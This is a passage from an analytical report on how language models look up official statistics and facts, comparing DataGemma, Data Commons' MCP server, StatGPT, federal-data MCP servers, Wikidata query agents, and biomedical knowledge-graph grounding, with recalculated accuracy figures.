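They tested RIG with two models, one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) and one with 27 billion. The paper gives the results as percentages, which convert into these counts:

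| RIG | 7 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent to Data Commons | 793 | 407 |
| Values returned | 366 | 114 |
| Returned value right | 211 (58%) | 67 (59%) |
| Model's own figure right | 18 (5%) | 19 (17%) |
| Both right | 8 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 119 | 31 |

Replacing the larger model's own figures with the retrieved ones would have corrected 56 and spoiled 8. That is a large gain, but the comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. The 5 and 17 percent are for the fine-tuned models' own figures, and the paper contains no such count for the original Gemma models. Fine-tuning seems to have made the models produce more statistics, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that it made the smaller one more likely to hallucinate.

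Most of the wrong values came from the translation program. It often returned something only loosely related to the question, in many cases because Data Commons had no data for the closest match, and the substitution hid that gap. Such errors made up 27 percent of the smaller model's returned values and 21 percent of the larger one's. In another 7 percent of cases, the model had written an irrelevant question.

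The paper states that only about 23 to 24 percent of queries got a response, but the counts in its own table work out to 46 percent for the smaller model (366 values from 793 queries) and 28 percent for the larger one. By the same counts, Data Commons supplied a correct value for 27 percent of the smaller model's queries and 16 percent of the larger model's. The most common reason for getting no value was that Data Commons did not have the dataset.

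For the RAG method, the researchers used Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters to write the queries. With the larger one, the 101 questions divide up as follows:

| RAG with the larger model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answer included figures from Data Commons | 29 |
| Data Commons had no relevant dataset | 31 |
| Gemma wrote incomplete or incorrect queries | 22 |
| Data Commons misinterpreted the queries | 5 |
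| Gemini did not use the tables it received | 6 |
| Question was not about public statistics | 8 |

The evaluators thus judged three more questions to be out of scope than the researchers had when they wrote the set. With the smaller model, 24 questions received figures. The paper's percentages for the other 77 questions are consistent with a total of 72, not 77, so they don't give a reliable count.

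Of the 190 figures in the 29 answers, 188 matched the tables. With the smaller model, 207 of 210 matched. Gemini 1.5 Pro without Data Commons gave figures for only 9 percent of the questions. It produced 28 figures, and 39 percent were accurate.

RAG's 99 percent and RIG's 58 percent measure different things, so they do not show that RAG was more reliable. For RIG, the evaluators judged whether the returned value was right for the user's question, so a bad translation counted as an error. For RAG, they compared the figures in the answer with the tables that the system had retrieved. If a user asked about diabetes and the program fetched a table on obesity, an answer that copied the obesity rates correctly but called them diabetes rates could still pass this check.

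Both methods used the same translation program, so RAG's tables may not have been much better chosen than RIG's values. If the tables were right as often as the values, the share of right figures in the larger model's answers would be 0.588 × 0.989, or about 58 percent. The real share could be higher because Gemini could ignore an unsuitable table, but the paper does not report it. The base model's 39 percent isn't directly comparable with the 99 percent, because the base model had no retrieved tables and the evaluators must have checked its figures against something else.

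Gemini was much worse at drawing conclusions from the figures than at copying them. In the larger model's set of answers, 24 of 123 inferences were wrong (20 percent) and another 5 had no support in the data. In the smaller model's set, 5 of 82 were wrong (6 percent) and 18 were unsupported. One typical mistake was to leave out a country that belonged in the top five. One unsupported inference was that a place with a median age of 35 has a large population of young professionals and families.

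Google's team designed the test and did most of the marking. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this and the small set of questions may limit how far the results generalise. Their account of who did the marking is inconsistent, since they also write that the people who checked the RIG answers were neither authors nor direct members of the team.

In a separate test, raters who did not know Data Commons preferred RIG to the original model 62 percent of the time for the smaller version and 76 percent for the larger. When a RAG answer contained Data Commons figures, they preferred it at least 92 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the raters liked answers with statistics, which would favour RIG whether or not the statistics were right.

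### The MCP server

On 24 September 2025, Google released an MCP server for Data Commons. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) describes it as a way for developers to use the data without learning the Data Commons API. The server needs no specially trained model. The biggest change is in how queries are translated. DataGemma wrote a question in English, and Google's program chose the variable. Ramaswami told Smooke that with the server, the user's own model turns the question into API calls and interprets the results.

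*Data Commons MCP Server*, ARJ999's repost of Google's 2025 code, includes the instructions that models receive. The model first searches for a concept, such as "unemployment rate", and a place. It gets back up to ten candidate variables by default and must choose one. In a second call, it sends the identifiers of that variable and the place, and receives the values, their main source and a list of alternative sources. The instructions forbid guessing identifiers.

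They also describe several sources of error. A search for "Scotland" can return Scotland County in the United States, so the model should ask for "Scotland, UK". The same concept may have different identifiers for countries and states. If the model leaves out the date, it gets the latest value, even if the user asked about an earlier year. For a question about every state in a country, the model checks five or six states and, if it finds data for them, assumes the others have it too.

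This design should reduce the most common error in the RIG test. A model given ten candidates can reject them all or search again in different words, whereas DataGemma had to accept whatever the program returned. But accuracy now depends on which model the user has connected.

At first, users had to run the server on their own machines, which ruled it out in some high-security settings. Google has run a free hosted version since 9 February 2026, as Moscoe announced. The user's model still does the translation, but Google can now improve the tools for everyone at once. By November 2026 there were six tools, according to Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*. One returns a variable's sources and available dates, and another handles figures that link two places, such as rice exports from Sri Lanka to Australia. The server also supplies "skills", detailed written procedures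 for common kinds of question. It does not yet support events or entities other than places.

Google has not published accuracy figures for the server in either form. Shah writes that it helps to reduce hallucinations but gives no measurement, and Google warns users in the documentation to double-check responses. There seems to be no independent test either. U.S. Digital Corps' *MCP Report* describes a US government team's attempt to use MCP to remedy chatbots' errors on two federal datasets, but the team did not test Google's server. In *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension*, Moscoe, Shah and Betts (2025) suggest that users compare results from Data Commons and Google Search in the same program, but they do not say how often the two disagree.

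The 2024 counts give some idea of how much improving translation could help. The system with the larger model would have returned figures for 62 of the 101 questions if it had avoided all 33 failures in writing queries, interpreting them and using the tables. Another 31 questions needed data that Data Commons did not have. The collection has since grown from about 250 billion data points to more than 400 billion, but some of that growth may be new years of existing series, which would fill few of those gaps. Most of the example questions in the paper concern American places, and questions about the rest of the world would probably have run into missing data more often.

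## Official figures from chatbots and from statistical databases

Someone who wants a single official figure can ask a chatbot to find it, or use a chatbot connected to the database of the agency that published it. Neither route requires a collection as large as Data Commons. Teams at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Market Research Society (a British professional body) and the U.S. Digital Corps (a government fellowship for technologists) have tested parts of these routes. All three teams favour the database, though the IMF and Digital Corps teams had built the tools they recommend.

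### Growth rates from the World Economic Outlook

The IMF publishes growth figures and forecasts in a regular report, the World Economic Outlook. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to use the latest issue to make a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they entered the prompt 25 times, in three ways.

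| How they entered the prompt | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Ten times in one conversation | 34% |
| Once in each of ten conversations | 17% |
| Five times in one conversation, with the report loaded | 14% |

The percentages are probably shares of individual figures. They can't be shares of whole tables, because 34 percent of ten tables is not a whole number. Each table should have 56 figures (seven countries over eight years), so a typical table from a fresh conversation would contain about ten correct ones.

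Surprisingly, ChatGPT did worst when it had the report. One possible reason is the format. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, notes that AI systems have trouble getting exact values from static tables designed for human readers. Chance may also have contributed. ChatGPT's input includes its earlier answers in a conversation, and it may repeat their mistakes, so five runs in one conversation are not independent tests. The same problem affects the 34 percent figure. The ten separate conversations are the best guide to what an ordinary user would have got.

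Neither the blog nor the IMF's summary of the paper specifies which version of ChatGPT the team used or whether the chatbot searched the web. If it did not, the runs without the report tested only the model's memory, which may not have included the latest issue.

Wrong figures of this kind are hard to spot. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) gives an example in which a chatbot put a government's debt at 117.1. The October 2024 World Economic Outlook listed gross debt as 123.256 and net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets, as 97.594. The chatbot's figure matches neither, but a reader who knew only the debt's rough size would have had no reason to doubt it.

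### British growth in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) gives each tool's answers, so some of the errors can be traced to their sources. On 4 and 5 June 2025 its authors, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked several chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose an old statistic because few websites were likely to have it, and took the right answer from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency.

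| Source of the figures | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current series | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Summary on Google's results page | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 13.2 or 3.7 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
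| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Duck.ai | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

DuckDuckGo's search page and Claude gave no figures. Perplexity's answer changed every time, and ChatGPT declined to answer when Nellis and Furness tried again on a later day. They also ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on their own computer without web access. It gave a different set of figures in each of four attempts, with the first-quarter figure ranging from −1.5 to 0.5.

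ChatGPT took its figures from an official but outdated page on the ONS website. The site has two pages for what appears to be the same series, and their addresses differ only in the last few characters. The older page's data ends in 2018 and shows growth of 5.0 and 0.1 percent for the first two quarters of 1973. The current page's data runs to 2025 and has the revised figures, 4.9 and 0.2 percent. Claude found the current page but got its annual figures instead of the quarterly ones, which may be why it did not answer.

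Google's summary looks far off, but at least one of its figures may be the correct answer to a different question. Multiplying the four official quarterly changes together (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996) gives 1.037, so the economy was 3.7 percent larger in the last quarter of 1973 than a year earlier. Google gave 3.7 percent as one of its two figures for that quarter. The summary probably mixed in growth since the same quarter of the previous year, when the question was about growth since the previous quarter.

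Nellis and Furness conclude that "few were right and none were repeatedly right". Their results don't fully support the second part, because they report only one run of Gemini, which was correct. They count Google's search summary against the same company, but it is a separate product from Gemini. The trial used one question and very few runs, so it can't provide an error rate for any of the tools.

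### A query instead of an answer

Nellis and Furness recommend StatGPT, the system that the IMF paper introduces. They had seen only demonstrations of it, and it was not yet connected to the UK data services they wanted it to use. Both work in data science, and Nellis runs a consultancy, so they have a professional interest in careful data work. EPAM, the software company that developed StatGPT with the IMF, has since promoted their findings in its *Market Research Society Report*.

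StatGPT users ask for a statistic in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites the request as a query in SDMX, a standard that statistical agencies have used since the early 2000s to exchange data. The system sends the query to the agency's API, which returns the stored values. According to the Market Research Society, a language model then uses these values to write the answer. DataGemma worked on a similar principle but used Google's collection instead of querying the agencies themselves.

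According to the IMF paper's abstract, users get "the exact published figures, every time". In his slides, Tebrake promises "no hallucinations" because the user controls the query and a database executes it. This design removes an important source of error, since the number no longer comes from the model's memory or guesswork. The agency's record is also right by definition if the goal is the published figure. The remaining possible points of failure are coverage, query translation and faithful reporting. Reporting is probably a small risk, since there were very few copying errors in the DataGemma tests, but query translation is a larger one.

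The IMF's summary includes no accuracy rate for StatGPT to compare with ChatGPT's 17 percent. EPAM describes every interaction as deterministic and consistent across sessions. A database normally returns the same value for the same query until someone updates the data, but a language model may write a different query when a user repeats or rewords a question.

### Several official figures for one request

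Tebrake's slides show why translation is difficult. For the request "I would like some economic growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries", he lists 20 possible sources, from the World Bank to the national agencies, and 11 series, mostly American. At least four of the series could reasonably answer a question about US inflation:

- The consumer price index for urban consumers tracks the cost of a basket of things that households in towns and cities buy.
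- The chained version of that index allows for people switching to cheaper goods when prices change.
- The personal consumption expenditure price index covers a wider range of spending, including health care that employers or the government pay for.
- The GDP deflator covers everything produced in the country, including exports and equipment for businesses, but excludes imports.

These measures usually give different rates. A query for any of them would return an exact published figure, but only one might suit, for example, a pension contract that names a particular index.

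"Growth" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the change in GDP since the previous quarter or since the same quarter a year earlier, and it may or may not include inflation. In the last quarter of 1973, British GDP was 0.4 percent lower than in the previous quarter but 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier. A user who asked only whether the economy was growing could get either answer from official data.

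The correct figure can also depend on the date of publication. cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, an unofficial connection to the IMF's databases, treats past issues of the World Economic Outlook as separate datasets and hides them unless the model requests them. If a user asks what growth the IMF was predicting in October 2025, a model that searches only the default list could return a later estimate.

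Choosing well depends on metadata, the descriptions that accompany the numbers. Data Stewards' commentary warns that when this metadata is incomplete, a system may treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) reports the same difficulty in trials with Brazilian data on parliamentary spending amendments and Uruguayan energy data. Connecting the model to the data was easier than giving it enough context to understand them, and the model often filled in missing context itself.

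StatGPT therefore changes the kind of mistake a user is likely to encounter. A chatbot's 117.1 appears in neither debt series, so a user who checked the report would catch it. A real figure from the wrong series is in the database, so a careless check would miss the mistake. The user can catch this second kind of mistake by reading the query, but only if they understand the codes. A safer system would show the name and date of the series beside every figure and, when several series fit, ask the user to choose one.

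### What the Digital Corps' 95 percent measures

Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested two US government datasets in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates rates of illness and related conditions for small areas. USAspending combines records of federal contracts, grants and loans from more than 400 sources. The Digital Corps published the study in May 2026, but the tests took place in July and August 2025.

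The team began with the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash). Both explained the datasets well. On questions about the methods behind PLACES, ChatGPT was right 93 percent of the time and Gemini 88 percent. But they almost never managed to retrieve a number. Researchers at the Urban Institute found a similar contrast with education and workforce data, according to an excerpt published by Giving Compass.

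Dates caused many of the errors on PLACES. The 2024 release contains data from 2022, but the models typically looked for 2022 data in the 2022 release. Only 17 percent of the API requests GPT-4.1 wrote were valid. It identified the right values when the team pasted the API's reply into the prompt, so the main difficulty was getting the data rather than reading them.

The team then built an MCP server for each dataset and reports that Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 18 percent without the servers to 95 percent with them. The announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026), misstates this as an improvement "by 95%"; the increase was 77 percentage points.

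Both percentages match simple averages of the scores on the two datasets. Without the servers, Claude answered none of the 10 PLACES questions and apparently got 7 of the 19 USAspending questions right, or 37 percent. With them, it got all 10 PLACES questions and 17 of the 19 USAspending questions (89.5 percent) right. One of the two misses was only partly wrong, and the other occurred because part of the USAspending API was down. If every question counts equally, the final score is 27 out of 29, or 93 percent.

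The improvement is large, and both versions of the test used the same model. FedScoop, a trade publication, instead compared the 95 percent with the earlier scores of 0 and 2.1 percent, which came from other models and partly different questions. The test was still favourable, because the team wrote the PLACES questions to exercise the server's tools, and the 19 USAspending questions were those that its server had the tools to answer. The servers therefore covered every question by design, whereas the most common reason for failure in the DataGemma test was the lack of a relevant dataset. In addition, seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about definitions and methods, which models could often answer from ordinary web pages.

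Three more USAspending questions needed parts of the API that the team had not connected. Claude apparently got none of them right with or without the server, so counting them would lower the overall score to 27 out of 32, or 84 percent. In some cases, Claude gave no answer without the server, but with it chose an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer. On PLACES, by contrast, Claude abstained on ten questions without the server and answered all ten correctly with it.

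PLACES also has more than one official figure for the same question. In 2022, an estimated 26.5 percent of adults in West Lafayette, Indiana, lacked social support. This is the crude rate, which describes the town's actual population. The age-adjusted rate, which assumes a standard mix of ages, was 22.3 percent and is better for comparing the town with other places. Claude distinguished the two correctly when it had access to the server, whose builders knew that the difference mattered.

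People can choose the wrong measure as well. One first-round question was which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The team's answer key lists Bradford County, with 5,110, and, by the age-adjusted measure, Putnam County, with 14,934. But according to the key for another question, 193,043 adults in Miami-Dade County, or 9 percent, have asthma, which implies a population of more than two million adults. Putnam could come first only if fewer than 1 percent of Miami-Dade's adults had depression. The team seems to have chosen the counties with the highest rates instead of the highest numbers, so a chatbot with the right answer would have been marked wrong.

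### Newer models

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 are now well behind the best models, and the systems in the British trial are equally old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of any of the three tests with models from late 2026. Newer models are better at using software, and a model that can run code might query a public API without a specially built server. That would weaken the Digital Corps' case for building such a server, although it could still supply the agency's advice on which measure to use.

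Mendoza and colleagues argue that agencies should build and maintain these servers themselves. Their programme is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which has since organised a hackathon for staff at GSA and other agencies to build MCP servers for their open data. The hackathon runs from September to November 2026. A useful test of the servers would include questions they can't answer and vague requests for "growth" or "inflation", and would count a figure from the wrong series as an error.

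## Wikidata, a structured source that anyone can edit

Unlike a statistical agency's database, Wikidata lets anyone add or change an entry, but programs can query it just as exactly. It opened in 2012 as a shared store of facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects, and now has around 119 million entries and 24,000 volunteers, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) lists search engines, Siri and Alexa among Wikidata's users, so a mistake in it can spread widely.

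### How Wikidata stores a fact

Every person, place or thing in Wikidata has an item, with an identifier that starts with Q. Every kind of fact has a property, with an identifier that starts with P. A statement that John Kasich was governor of Ohio would have these parts:

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | What the statement is about | John Kasich |
| Property | The kind of fact | position held (P39) |
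| Value | The fact itself | governor of Ohio (Q17989863) |
| Qualifiers | Details that limit the statement | start time (P580) 10 January 2011; end time (P582) 14 January 2019 |
| Reference | The source | an official biography |
| Rank | Preferred, normal or deprecated | normal |

Rank matters when an item has several values for one property. A city may have a population figure for each census, and editors can mark the latest as preferred. They can also mark a value as deprecated if a source gives it but they know it is wrong. A simple query returns the preferred statements, or the normal ones if none are preferred.

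### A short query and some wrong ones

Programs query Wikidata in SPARQL, a standard language for searching knowledge graphs. The question "How many people live in the capital of Australia?" becomes:

```
SELECT ?number WHERE {
  wd:Q408 wdt:P36 ?capital .
  ?capital wdt:P1082 ?number .
}
```

SELECT names the unknown to return, and WHERE introduces the conditions. A question mark marks an unknown, "wd:" marks an item and "wdt:" marks a property. Q408 is Australia, P36 is "capital" and P1082 is "population". The first condition finds the capital, and the second finds that city's population. Zhang and Tsuda (2026) report in *SAGA* that their system stopped after the first condition and returned Canberra instead of its population, 381,488.

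Wrong identifiers can be harder to notice. Zhang and Tsuda describe an older system that requested the population of FC Porto's stadium (P1082) instead of its capacity (P1083). Stadiums don't normally have populations, so this query would probably return nothing. But the same system also picked the wrong item for Bertrand Russell and counted that item's awards, and a count always returns a number, even if it is zero.

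A system can also choose the wrong property and return a fact that is true but doesn't answer the question. In an example from *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper's system looked up where the film *A Bronx Tale* was shot when the user wanted to know where the story takes place. The system's interface shows which property the answer came from, so an attentive user can catch the mistake.

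### Writing the query in one attempt

That system, WikiSP, came from Stanford University. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model, to turn each question into a single query. They judged that no model could memorise all the identifiers, so they let LLaMA write "manufacturer" instead of P176 and used a separate program to find the items that a question mentions.

WikiSP correctly answered 65 percent of the test questions in WikiWebQuestions, a set of real questions from Google's search suggestions, and 76 percent of the questions in a separate development set. When a query returned nothing, the system gave GPT-3's answer and labelled it a guess. This combination answered 4 percent of the development questions wrong.

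People who use Wikidata for research often ask harder questions. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) collects 320 such questions from a forum where users request help with queries. One user asked for the mathematician Leonhard Euler's doctoral advisers, their advisers and so on, and four generations of his students. WikiSP scored 7.1 out of 100 on the test questions, and GPT-4o scored 3.9 when it wrote each query in one attempt. An agent built on GPT-4o, also called SPINACH, scored 45.3.

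These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for lists that are incomplete or include wrong entries. If the correct answer has ten names and a system returns eight, six of them correct, it scores 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 67 percent. On a stricter measure that counts only exactly right answers, the agent scored 16.4 percent and GPT-4o scored 0.6 percent.

### Why it helps to explore

An agent is a model that works in steps and chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. The SPINACH agent can search for a name, read an item's statements, look at examples of a property in use, run a query or stop. In one case, it had to count the instruments played by musicians linked to the University of Washington. Its first full query failed because it had invented an identifier. It then ran simpler queries, read an item's entry, found the mistake and wrote a query that worked.

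*GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) uses the example of asking who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. A model that writes the query in a single attempt, without search, will almost certainly invent the identifier for "governor of Ohio". It also needs to know that Wikidata represents the office as one item, rather than as a combination of "governor" and "Ohio", and stores the dates in qualifiers. The query must allow for a missing end date, because the governor may still be in office. An agent can learn most of this by looking at one governor's entry.

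Zhang and Tsuda's comparison is the fairest because they ran every method on the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their agent, SAGA, works like SPINACH but hides properties that don't suit the type of item. The table gives F1 scores on four sets of questions.

| Question set | One attempt | SPINACH agent | SAGA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | 16.5 | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 18.1 | 34.4 | 51.5 |
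| SPINACH | 3.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 3.9 | 25.8 | 28.3 |

One question was who authored WikiLeaks, and both agents' searches first returned an item for a Christian prayer. The SPINACH agent then queried the prayer's founder. SAGA's filter had hidden the "founder" property because it doesn't apply to prayers, so the model searched again and found the organisation. But the filter also hid 38 percent of the properties that correct queries needed.

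Training can make up for a lack of exploration when the questions are predictable. In *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026), a small fine-tuned model first writes the structure of a query in words and then finds the identifiers. It scored 80.4 on WikiWebQuestions, which has thousands of training examples, against 75.4 for the GRASP agent with GPT-4.1. On QALD-10, which has only 412 training examples, it scored 38.9 against 71.9. GRISP can change its identifiers but not the structure. With the correct structures supplied, its score on the full QALD-10 test rose from 39.6 to 86.9, so most of its errors were in the structure, which an agent could revise.

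Agents also need a way to tell when a query is wrong, because a wrong query can still return a result. GRISP accepts the first query that returns anything, and 46 percent of the queries it returned on QALD-10 scored zero. Walter and Bast point out that a list of British monarchs without Elizabeth II is clearly wrong, but that seeing this takes knowledge of the world.

### The best recent results

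After training on similar questions, GRISP scored 91.1 on SimpleQuestions, a Wikidata test in which a single fact answers each question. The highest score by an agent on an established Wikidata test is 82.3, which GRASP achieved with OpenAI's o4-mini on a sample of 100 questions from QALD-10. GRASP's best score on the much harder forum questions was 42.6, compared with 39.2 for the original SPINACH answers under the same marking.

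*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 new questions and a February 2026 copy of Wikidata. Half the questions name an item and ask for one fact about it. The rest are multi-hop questions, which describe things without naming them, such as a Formula One race held in 1986 at a street circuit.

The researchers gave the models the same 13 search functions in two ways. In the first, the model called them one at a time and every result went into its input. In the second, it wrote Python programs that called the functions, stored the results and printed only the parts the model selected.

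| Model and method | Single facts (of 50) | Multi-hop (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Python | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct calls | 40 | 20 |
| gpt-6-luna, Python | 42 | 19 |
| gpt-6-luna, direct calls | 40 | 9 |

When gpt-6-luna called the functions through Python, it made an average of 15,575 calls per multi-hop question, compared with 13 when it called them directly. This let it search much more widely with little extra text to read. Both methods rejected any identifier that had not appeared in the question or an earlier result, which prevented the models from inventing identifiers.

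An open model running on a single graphics processor had the best total, 74 out of 100. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might score higher with more. But the test favours Wikidata, because Chenene and colleagues built the questions from its contents. They also told the models that every question had an answer, so the scores don't measure how well a model abstains when Wikidata lacks the fact.

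### The Wikidata Embedding Project

Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that oversees Wikidata, launched the Embedding Project on 1 October 2025 to make the right item easier to find. The project is a free database that lets programs search Wikidata by meaning instead of exact wording. The organisation's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) claimed that developers of generative AI could use Wikidata's data directly for the first time, although WikiSP had been querying it two years earlier.

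The team spent a year converting 30 million entries into embeddings, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025). That is about a quarter of the total. The project also has an MCP server that offers keyword search and search by meaning, according to pretalx's *Philippe Saadé*, a conference profile of the project's manager. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (2026) adds that the server can run SPARQL queries. A model can therefore use the server to explore Wikidata in much the same way as the agents above.

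Better search should help, since one open model's score on QALD-10 fell from 61.7 to 43.8 when Walter and Bast removed GRASP's search functions. But search can't correct badly structured queries, which were GRISP's main weakness. None of the tests described here used the new database.

### What volunteers have entered

Wikidata's coverage depends on what interests its volunteers and what data they can import. Xu and colleagues adapted WikiWebQuestions from a question set written for Freebase, an older knowledge graph that has since closed. They dropped 9 percent of the questions, some because Wikidata lacked the facts, such as countries' trading partners. The original set already excluded questions that Freebase couldn't answer, so the gap for ordinary search questions is probably larger.

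Coverage of a subject can also be partial. A query for an author's books can look for books with that author or read the author's "notable works" property. Xu and colleagues found that many authors have no entry for this property and that the lists are often incomplete. A model that queries this property may return a short list with no sign that anything is missing.

Language affects whether a model can find a fact in Wikidata. Identifiers are the same in every language, but the search functions match names that volunteers entered. Chenene and colleagues reserved part of their sample for items with descriptions only in Arabic, Russian or Chinese. If such an item also lacks an English name, a model searching in English may miss it, even though it could read the facts once it found the item.

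### References and errors

Wikidata's guidelines, quoted in *WDV* (2022), describe it as a collection of links to sources, not a store of "facts about the world". But editors can add statements without references, and some references are irrelevant to the statements they are meant to support. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) found that 98 percent of links to Wikipedia pages and 90 percent of links to other websites were relevant. Only 26 percent of "stated in" references, which name a source but may not link to it, were relevant.

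Wikidata's own policy nevertheless discourages references to Wikipedia. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for scoring the quality of items, excludes references that editors imported from other Wikimedia projects. This is sensible, because a date copied from Wikipedia will match the Wikipedia page whether or not it is right. *SQuIREL* gives equal weight to the number of references per statement and the number of different references, so an item with ten statements that all cite the same book would score 0.55 out of 1.

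A score like this counts references without checking whether they support the statements. *WDV* is a step towards automating that check. It is a dataset of Wikidata statements rewritten as ordinary sentences, which a program can compare with the text of a source.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often Wikidata is wrong about little-known facts. It reports an audit of 557 questions based on such facts, which corrected 4 answers, reworded 64 questions and replaced another 51. The confirmed errors amount to 0.7 percent, but some of the replaced questions may also have had wrong answers, so the rate could be as high as 10 percent. In one case, Wikidata credited a Giacometti sculpture to a bronze foundry. Other entries give one side of a dispute, such as which country a cape in Crimea belongs to.

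Such errors don't lower the scores in most tests of querying, which use Wikidata itself as the ground truth.

### Vandalism

Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that in 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhone users who asked for the anthem got the song as the answer. The voice assistant had presented a false entry from an open database as an ordinary fact. The prank did little harm, but a false statement in a medical graph could do more.

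Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to read. Since 2016 a program called ORES has helped them by scoring edits for likely vandalism, mainly from information about the editor and the edit. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a replacement that also examines the content. It turns each change into text, which a multilingual language model scores. A second program combines the scores with details such as the age of the editor's account.

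In a test on edits made by people, volunteers would have to review 29 percent of edits to find 99 percent of the vandalism with the new system, compared with 55 percent with ORES. The new system also did better on 755 edits that an experienced editor had labelled. It still needed testing with Wikidata's editors before they could adopt it.

The main test counts an edit as vandalism if another editor reversed it. A plausible false date that nobody noticed would count as a good edit, both in the test and in the training data. The system is probably better at catching pranks like the Bulgarian one than at catching careful attempts to mislead, especially from long-established accounts.

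These tools examine edits, so they can't catch a statement that becomes false without being edited. Roku, the streaming company, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019. The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that Wikidata still listed Los Gatos. A reference from before the move would support the old location, so a user who checked the source could still get the wrong answer.

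## Biomedical databases and what the model already knows

Looking a fact up improves an answer only if the model would have got it wrong from memory. Biomedicine is a good field for testing how often that happens, because some of its facts are in every textbook and others are almost only in databases. In experiments, lookup made almost no difference on a medical exam, which tests textbook facts, but it raised the best score more than fourfold on a genetics test, which covers facts found mainly in databases.

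Suppose a model answers a share *m* of the questions correctly from memory. Lookup then corrects a share *f* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Its accuracy changes by:

change = (1 − m) × f − m × s

A near-zero change in the exam score may mean that the model already knew nearly everything, that the lookup rarely found what was missing, or that the lookup spoiled as many answers as it corrected.

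### A medical exam with and without a graph

The exam experiment comes from *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026). Mandarapu and Kunkunuru both work at samyama.ai, which makes the graph database they used. They loaded the database with PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph that links drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

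Each model answered from memory and with two kinds of lookup. In the simpler one, a program found the graph entries closest in meaning to the question and supplied the facts directly attached to them. In the other, an agent built on GPT-4.1 identified the entities in the question, wrote a query, and tried again up to twice if it got an error or an empty result. The same agent wrote the queries for all four models, so differences in query-writing skill could not affect the comparison.

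| Model | Memory | Simple lookup | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so the largest change, a loss of 3.4 points, amounts to five questions. All the changes are within the margins of error. An early trial suggested that lookup raised weak models' scores by 25 points and lowered strong models' scores by 12.5, but it used only eight questions, so those changes amount to two questions and one question. The pattern disappeared in the larger test.

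By 2024, strong models had little room to improve on MedQA. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent with careful prompting alone. Med-Gemini, a medical model that could also search the web, had reached 91.1 percent.

### Facts that no model could have learned

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote multiple-choice questions from it. No training text contains these facts, and the random names offer no clues, so a model without the graph can only guess among four options. Any score well above 25 percent must therefore come from the lookup, whereas with real facts nobody can be sure how much of a right answer came from memory.

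On their own, the four models got between 21.3 and 23.3 percent right. With the same agent as before, they got between 98.7 and 100 percent right.

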